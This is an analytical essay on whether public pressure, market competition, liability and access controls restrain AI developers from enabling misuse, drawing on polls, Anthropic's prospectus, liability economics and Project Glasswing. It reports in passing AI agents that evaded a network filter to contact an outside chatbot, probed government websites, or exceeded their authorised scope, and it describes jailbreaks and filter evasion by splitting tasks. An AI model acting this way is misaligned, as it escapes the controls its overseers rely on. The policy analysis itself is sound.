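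Pressure is a more plausible cause of what the companies promised in September. A few days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But Altman also wrote that slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so Coxon may have sped up a decision the company was already considering. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller concession than stopping work.

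OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September. The Press Trust of India traces the pause to an agent that got around a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to its own agents' actions.

The two companies did change, and OpenAI announced its first pause about five weeks after the attack. But that pause was temporary, and another agent evaded its controls less than a month after the largest training run resumed. All these measures came after the breach, but before anything catastrophic happened.

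The measures also did little about misuse. Pausing training may stop an agent from escaping during training, but a criminal can keep using models that are already available. Coxon's main worry was AI that improves itself and escapes human control. A company could satisfy critics who share that worry without doing anything to stop a user who wants to attack a hospital.

Members of Congress responded to that summer's alarm with bills, but none became law before the elections. One proposal would let the government block unsafe models. More than 100 Democrats urged the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess to work on AI safeguards, but he sent members home to campaign. Common Dreams expected no serious progress until a new Congress met in January 2027. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax, met technology leaders and announced that they had signed a voluntary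 accord to police themselves.

### How worried voters are, and how much it matters to them

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC polling centre conducted from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

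In another poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many people therefore worry about cyberattacks that could hurt them, even if they have never experienced one.

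People who worry about AI don't necessarily have a way to act on that worry. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither major party to handle AI well. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes Ron Theusch, a lorry driver from Minnesota who feared for his job but did not think he could do anything to control the technology.

Politicians also care about how strongly voters feel. After the November 2026 elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that had driven people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

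An NBC News exit poll seems to contradict Buchanan's result, probably because the questions differed. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. A voter who has to name one main issue may choose the cost of living but still call data centres crucial when asked about them separately.

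Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but most of that opposition had little to do with misuse. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers. People can see data centres and check their electricity bills, but they have no similar way to see what information about viruses a model can provide.

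Voters moved politicians on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Pressure worked because an outside group could check the permits. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had made data centres central to her campaign, although CBS News exit polls suggest that the economy and Trump's unpopularity mattered more nationally.

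The elections also tested whether money could outweigh public opinion. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many had safe seats. Public First, which favours stricter regulation and receives money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. These success rates are weak evidence of either group's influence, because the groups chose different kinds of races.

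Individual races are more informative, though their results are mixed. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor but publicly backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

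### The best case for pressure, and its limit

80,000 Hours makes the strongest case for public pressure. It argues that politicians fear blame for a disaster, especially one they were warned about and could have prevented, and that this fear can make them act before anyone dies. It also thinks the public as a whole could have more influence than the AI companies. If AI safety became a top national priority, the US government could find the people and machines it needed to control, because the most advanced models require tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips in large buildings at known locations.

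Some evidence suggests that politicians listen to constituents. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which over 90 per cent of congressional staff thought a visit or personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Staff have a reason to flatter constituents, so the true effect may be smaller. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than spending by the AI industry. Donalds's position on state rules fits that prediction.

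But 80,000 Hours hopes politicians will give the government control over the pace of AI development. An opinion piece in The Progressive similarly argues that the public has leverage because data centres need land, permits and electricity, and should use it to stop new facilities for training the largest models until the government has enforceable safety standards. Both argue that the public could win a restriction, so they do not count against claim 4.

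Even this route is slow. As a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out, an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block it. If Congress does nothing until January 2027, six months will have passed since the Hugging Face breach. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four to seven months, so some of the capabilities that alarmed people in July could be available to download by then.

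80,000 Hours also concedes that AI is not yet a top priority for voters. It expects future incidents to raise their concern quickly, and events in 2026 suggest that this is right. But someone has to suffer the incident first. This may be acceptable for cybercrime, because attacks happen constantly and a small one can warn people about a larger one. An attack on a single hospital could persuade a government to pay for better security at the others.

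An engineered pandemic may give no such warning. A person building a pathogen would want to keep it secret, and the first release could be the disaster. Until then, politicians might decide the danger was exaggerated because no attacks had happened, and voters would have no victims to be angry about.

Warnings could come from people who see the evidence earlier, such as employees and independent evaluators. Coxon and his former colleagues showed that such warnings can reach a huge audience. But most employees depend on the company for their income, and evaluators depend on it for access. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas. A subpoena could force a company to reveal a dangerous test result. Public anger alone cannot do that if nobody outside the company knows the result exists.

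## Testing market competition and liability as a check

Competition could restrain developers without any public campaign. A business that loses confidence in one AI company can buy from another, and the company that lost the sale has a reason to improve. If this makes developers careful enough about misuse, claim 4 is false.

Amodei calls his version of this argument the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies copy them. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

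Amodei is judging his own strategy here. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

Large customers may have more influence than recruits. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and were not bound by long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic told investors it believed the market would reward trustworthy and secure AI. The statement appeared in a draft prospectus, the document a company prepares before selling shares to the public.

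### Which safety buyers will pay for

A hospital that buys an AI tool wants it to keep patient records private and follow instructions, and will pay more for one that does. But the hospital gains almost nothing from a filter that stops another customer from attacking a different hospital. The filter may make the tool less useful if it also refuses requests from the hospital's own security engineers.

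Economists call a harm to someone outside a transaction an externality. Neither the buyer nor the seller bears the harm, so the seller has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm, of which only $4 million would fall on customers. Customers will pay at most $4 million more for the safer product, so the developer would lose at least $6 million by adopting a safeguard that leaves society $40 million better off.

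Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes product accidents from other accidents. He finds that market forces add to the incentives from liability when products cause accidents, but provide too little discipline for other kinds of catastrophe.

Developers have some reason to care about outsiders, because a catastrophe would damage their reputations. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash against the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But a shared reputation also weakens the incentive to be careful, because a careful company may still suffer for a rival's mistake and the rival bears only part of the damage it causes.

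Safety research has the same problem. Amodei counts on other companies adopting techniques that Anthropic publishes. This is good for the public, but it means Anthropic pays for research that also helps its competitors. For this reason, Trout expects developers to spend too little on safety research. Anthropic says it devoted roughly 6 per cent of its research computing power to safety in one sample week in July 2026. CNA reports that Anthropic also told investors the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

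### How developers have behaved under competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

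This change has a reasonable defence, which is that a pause by Anthropic alone may not keep the capability away from attackers if a less careful company is just as capable. But every developer in a close race can use the same defence, and supporters of competition are relying on a close race.

Two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber skills, with added safeguards. By June Anthropic had itself released a public version, Fable 5.

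In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still defends the race to the top but acknowledges that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He argues that companies also need to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic promised to take only the first of his three steps on its own, which was to admit independent evaluators. The second, agreeing on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires cooperation from the other companies and some help from governments.

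Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which implies that a developer that slowed down alone would lose some. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. This did not break a promise, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress.

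Others think competition between developers is the problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects the worst outcomes when a few unregulated companies compete for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy the leader's speed as well as its safety practices, which does more harm than good if even the best practices are inadequate.

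The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of such a race between two players, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In one of the four possible outcomes, both players would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will keep going, so an enforceable agreement could help them both. Misuse may be a harder case, because much of the harm falls on outsiders and the companies may not want to pause.

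Developers have sometimes acted against their short-term commercial interests. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after the model did badly in safety tests, and that Altman signalled the company would not go ahead with its share listing amid growing safety risks. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

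However, customers would care about the problem with OpenAI's model. Reuters reported that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. By contrast, a model that helps a criminal write malware is doing what its user asked. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is therefore better evidence that a developer will give up sales to protect third parties, although the organisations that got access included some very large potential customers.

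### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. The seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

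The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no voice in how Anthropic is run. They will have votes, but the founders can outvote them. This could help third parties, because shareholders who want faster releases cannot force the founders to agree. But a hospital patient has no power over the company either, and Delaware law allows only stockholders with a minimum holding to sue over how directors balance the interests of shareholders and third parties.

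The duty to consider outsiders may also cost Anthropic money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would value the shares less because of this duty. If so, they would be penalising the company for promising to protect people who are not its customers.

The company also has strong reasons to keep releasing models. Its revenue depends on new models, and CNA reports that the company told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was an inherent part of staying at the frontier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Finding a dangerous capability after release could force it to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense.

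The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) puts Anthropic's agreements to buy computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of them. Mowshowitz puts the total closer to $800 billion. Even the lower figure averages $47.5 billion a year, about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. Common Dreams argues that such commitments discourage any pause, including one that Anthropic's safety researchers might recommend. It adds that once pension funds own the company's shares, millions of households will have a financial interest in opposing a slowdown.

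The finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies routinely list everything that might go wrong. A warning about the cost of testing therefore does not prove that Anthropic will test less. Mowshowitz even thinks the company understates to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. But Anthropic evidently expects some kinds of caution to lose it business, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the market will reward such caution.

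### When liability works

If third parties could recover their losses from developers, developers would save money by preventing misuse. Guirado argues in Persuasion that carmakers fitted seat belts and airbags because they knew they would pay for cutting corners. She also credits insurers and legislators, so liability is only part of her explanation.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil writes that negligence is the only route clearly open to victims under US law. They would have to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model, tricking it into giving help its safeguards should block, and uses it to run a huge scam. If the developer had done all the standard tests, it would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Courts do not usually consider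 whether it was reasonable to release the model at all.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between suing after a harm and regulating before it:

- **Knowledge:** liability leaves decisions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the risks better than a regulator does.
- **Assets:** liability is too weak if the harm could exceed what the company is able to pay.
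- **Escape from suit:** liability is also too weak if victims cannot identify who is responsible or prove their case.
- **Administrative cost:** liability is usually cheaper, because courts act only when somebody has suffered harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

Developers understand their own models best, which mostly favours liability over regulation, but a government may know more about what terrorists are trying to do. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, though a single cyberattack could produce thousands of lawsuits.

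The other two considerations depend on the harm. If an attacker used a hosted model to close one company's website, the developer could afford the damages and its records might show what the model contributed. Victims of an engineered pandemic might never learn which model the attacker used, and no developer could compensate them all. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports rules that apply before a pandemic, but these could be testing requirements rather than limits on release.

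### A precaution the developer would refuse

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster that causes $1 trillion of harm, and its developer has $100 billion of assets. A precaution costing $2 billion would reduce the probability of the disaster by one percentage point. Its value is:

- **to society:** 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion
- **to the developer:** 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

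The precaution costs $2 billion and is worth five times that to society. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so the precaution would save it only $1 billion in expected losses. If it cares only about money, it will not take the precaution. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court cannot make it pay the full damages.

The result depends on how much a court could recover:

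| Recoverable assets | Value of the precaution to the developer | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | No |
| $131 billion | $1.31 billion | No |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | Break-even |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | Yes |

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which is less than the $200 billion break-even point for justifying the precaution. Investors may value the whole company at up to $2 trillion, but its shares would probably collapse after such a disaster, and at least a tenth of that value would have to survive for victims to claim. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the break-even point would rise to $400 billion.

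### Strict liability and punitive damages

Weil wants courts to treat developing frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law makes people who do these things pay for the harm that results, however careful they were. Under this rule, called strict liability, a developer would have to consider whether to release a model at all, as well as whether to run the standard tests.

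In a letter to California legislators, Anthropic proposed a narrower rule under which a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it. Weil objects that the best known practices may not be good enough, and that a developer following them would then owe nothing.

Strict liability might discourage useful releases. Weil replies that if the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the damages. But a developer that has to pay for all the harm and earns only part of the benefit may be too cautious. If a model finds a flaw in a browser, for example, the repair protects millions of people who never paid for the model.

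Strict liability also does nothing about judgment-proof companies, which cannot pay the damages they owe. Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss. If a model caused a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk as well as the harm.

This works only if near misses are common. In the example above, suppose there were 1,000 near misses for every $1 trillion disaster. A court could charge the developer an affordable $1 billion for each near miss, and the payments would add up to the full harm. If there were only ten near misses, each payment would have to be $100 billion, which is everything the developer owns. The precaution would also have to prevent near misses about as well as it prevents disasters.

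Cyberattacks probably produce enough near misses, but engineered pandemics may not. If a terrorist fails to grow a virus, no one is injured, so no one can sue. Weil accepts that if such near misses are rare, governments may need to consider restricting developers by requiring approval for AI models, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

American courts might also reject very large awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Under Weil's scheme, a near miss that caused $1 million of actual damage could justify a $1 billion award.

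### Compulsory insurance

Another way to deal with a judgment-proof company is to require it to insure itself for more than it owns. If the developer in the example had $150 billion of insurance cover on top of its $100 billion of assets, the precaution would save the developer and its insurer an expected $2.5 billion between them. An insurer that priced the risk accurately would pass on its share of the saving through lower premiums, so the developer would have a reason to spend the $2 billion.

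Insurance also creates moral hazard, because the insurer pays for the company's mistakes. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can make the company bear part of each loss, charge riskier companies more, inspect the companies it covers, or refuse to cover those that ignore safety rules. It can also pay for safety research. But insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers, or encourage companies to comply only on paper and hide information.

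Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that harm people other than the product's buyers, since the market does least to prevent those. He recommends requiring frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. A specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, would cover a few major developers, though he does not expect one to appear unless the government intervenes. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned, because it would still bear its own risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in this solution.

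But insurers may not have enough money. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes. The US government dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by capping what plant operators had to pay. Weil opposes a cap for AI because a developer would have no financial reason to prevent harm above that amount.

An insurance requirement could also restrict developers. If the law requires a developer to insure a model before releasing it and every insurer refuses, the developer cannot release the model. Insurers would then be making the decision that supporters of restriction want a regulator to make.

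### Proposals to widen or narrow liability

Congress has considered both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people sue developers over defective AI systems, as they can sue the makers of other products. Under the bill, a hospital hit by a cyberattack would probably still have to show that a defect in the model contributed to the damage.

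Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish technical information about their models. The bill would make little difference to victims of misuse, because it mainly concerns mistakes in professional work. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed them by then.

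Common Dreams proposes going further than either bill by making executives personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings. Neither the company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf. An executive's savings would cover almost none of a $1 trillion disaster, but personal liability might still change the decision about the $2 billion precaution, because the company's bankruptcy would no longer protect the executive who refused it.

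## Testing access controls as a check

Public pressure and liability give developers a reason to be careful, and access controls are one precaution they can take. If these controls keep malicious users away from a model's dangerous capabilities well enough, claim 4 is false.

### The layers and how each one fails

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can combine five layers of protection:

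| Layer | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Anonymous users, and banned users who come back under a new name | Stolen or borrowed identities |
| Vetted-user programmes | People with no professional need for the capability | A dishonest employee or a hacked account |
| Filters on requests and answers | People who openly ask for dangerous help | Jailbreaks, and tasks split into innocent-looking steps |
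| Account monitoring | Misuse that only shows up across many requests | It may notice an attack after the damage |
| Protection of the parameters | Thieves who would run the model themselves | A single theft bypasses all the other layers |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains how the company vets security professionals. An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while a company supplies its legal name and registration number. Applicants can ask for one of three tiers:

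- **Defense Access** is for people who investigate attacks, analyse malicious software or check whether a reported flaw is real.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with the owner's permission.
- **Specialized Access** is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

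The conditions get stricter as the permitted work gets more dangerous. Organisations in the upper two tiers must carry out background checks, and they can give access to at most 75 people for Red Team work and 25 for Specialized work. These limits make sense because an attacker needs to bribe or hack only one approved user.

Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations. Monitoring can also come too late. By the time Anthropic disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers had broken into a few of their targets.

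Someone who stole a model's parameters could run it with no identity check, filter or monitoring, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing its parameters. According to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, Amodei considers this a minor commercial threat to Anthropic and worries more that the copy would have the dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

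### A public model and its less restricted twin

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 is for vetted users. Fable 5, the public version, has filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. According to the Stimson Center, when a filter flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. At first, Anthropic told users about the switch unless the request was flagged for suspected distillation. After AI researchers objected to being misled, Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too.

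According to iXBT, Amodei said Anthropic had planned the wider release for February but spent another four months strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI also reserves a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved security professionals.

The hard part is deciding what to filter, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber filters to sort requests into four categories:

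- **Prohibited:** help with ransomware, spyware or sabotage, which the filters should always block.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that security testers do legitimately, such as writing an attack to prove that a flaw is dangerous. The filters should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit it to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual use:** for example, finding flaws that other models can already find. The filters should allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
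- **Benign:** debugging, installing repairs or studying an attack that has already happened. The filters should allow these.

The filters make mistakes, so Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin by blocking requests that are probably harmless but look somewhat like dangerous ones. The margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that a wider margin blocks more harmless requests, but its explanation doesn't include a refusal rate.

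As a made-up example, suppose people send a model a million security-related requests a day, and 100 of them are malicious.

| Filter | Share of malicious requests blocked | Malicious requests blocked | Share of harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 90% | 90 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| Wide margin | 99% | 99 | 10% | About 100,000 |

The wider margin stops nine more malicious requests and refuses about 90,000 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each extra malicious request stopped. That might be worthwhile if one of the nine could help somebody make a pathogen, but it probably isn't if the worst of them would help somebody deface a school's website. Vetting makes the choice easier, because the professionals a wide margin would hinder most can apply for a narrower one.

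*Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of its filters at three levels of access. At each level, Opus 5.5 tried ten simulated attacks, five times each. For unvetted users, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

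The filters at the Defense tier cut the model's success rate from 68 per cent to 8 per cent, although that tier does not cover simulated attacks. The result for unvetted users is encouraging, but it does not measure how well the filters stop a determined attacker who disguises each request, or how often they refuse harmless work. Anthropic's public models still "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and the company says it is trying to reduce mistaken refusals of secure coding.

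Jailbreaks are the other kind of error. Amazon reported one in Fable 5 to the White House three days after the model's release, and the report led to the June export controls. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily someone could discover them.

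One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before then, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. This example applies the idea of marginal risk to filters. It also implies that a filter protects people less as open-weight models improve, even if nobody gets past it.

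### Project Glasswing and the patching backlog

If access controls only work for a while, their value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Project Glasswing is the best available test of this. From 7 April 2026, about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before others had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

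The model found flaws easily. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic reported on 22 May that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

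Repairing them was much slower, particularly in open-source software, which anyone can use and modify and is often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and Coopersmith's message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (2026).

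| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet, so the 23,019 candidates the model found may not all be real flaws. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 candidates that the model rated as serious. They confirmed 91 per cent as real and 62 per cent as serious.

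By May, about six weeks after the launch, maintainers had patched 6 per cent of the reported flaws. Some had probably had longer than six weeks, because Anthropic had already been scanning for a few months. By November, almost seven months after the launch, they had patched 12 per cent. Open-weight models trail frontier models by four to seven months, so most of the flaws were still unpatched when attackers could expect to have similar tools. The November count also includes flaws found by other Claude models, so the comparison with May is inexact.

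Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the backlog roughly tripled. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic never reported another flaw.

Anthropic gave three explanations in May. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many were still within that period. Anthropic also misses some patches because maintainers do not always announce them. But it conceded a real problem too, which was that some maintainers were so overloaded that they had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

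The 90-day explanation no longer applies to the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, 967 (61 per cent) would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these may never have needed one, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports without an independent check. A maintainer may also decide a real flaw is not worth fixing.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) finds it odd that maintainers had patched almost nothing and suspects "something fishy about the data". He objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing the details, and he denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

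Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, since publishing them would help attackers. Its dashboard now lists a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can check them against the fingerprint, which makes it harder to change a finding afterwards. But a fingerprint can't show how serious a flaw is or whether a cheaper model would have found it, so it is still reasonable for Schneier to doubt that the model is superior.

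The figures from partner organisations are larger and harder to check. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says that partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the data came from only 33 organisations. About 200 had access by then, so the total would be five times higher only if the others found nearly as many flaws each. They may have found fewer if the organisations with the most to report were also the most willing to answer.

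Punto Informatico also reports more than 9,300 patches for the roughly 135,000 flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found, which suggests a repair rate of about 7 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because one patch can fix several flaws, and unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has not published what share of the partners' flaws the partners have repaired.

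Organisations with enough staff can move quickly. Companies repairing their own code with a public Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

Counting flaws also understates what Glasswing achieved, since a repair to Firefox protects far more people than a repair to a program hardly anyone uses. Still, Anthropic admits in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

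### Why access controls only buy time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that access controls can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it. She is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such capabilities from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into models.

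Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two possible policy targets. One is the frontier, meaning the best model at any given time. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Once somebody has reached that level, the cost of matching it falls quickly. She thinks that what once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

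A particular misuse requires a fixed level of capability. A terrorist who wants to make smallpox needs a model that is good enough for the task, even if better ones exist. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

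Toner still sees value in the delay before dangerous models become widely available. It gives defenders an adaptation buffer, which she wants governments and companies to treat as a deadline. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. OpenAI had already warned that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, so in Toner's view the buffer for that capability had begun.

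For cybersecurity, she suggests training the people who run critical infrastructure, getting the best models into defensive products before attackers have equivalent ones, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples.

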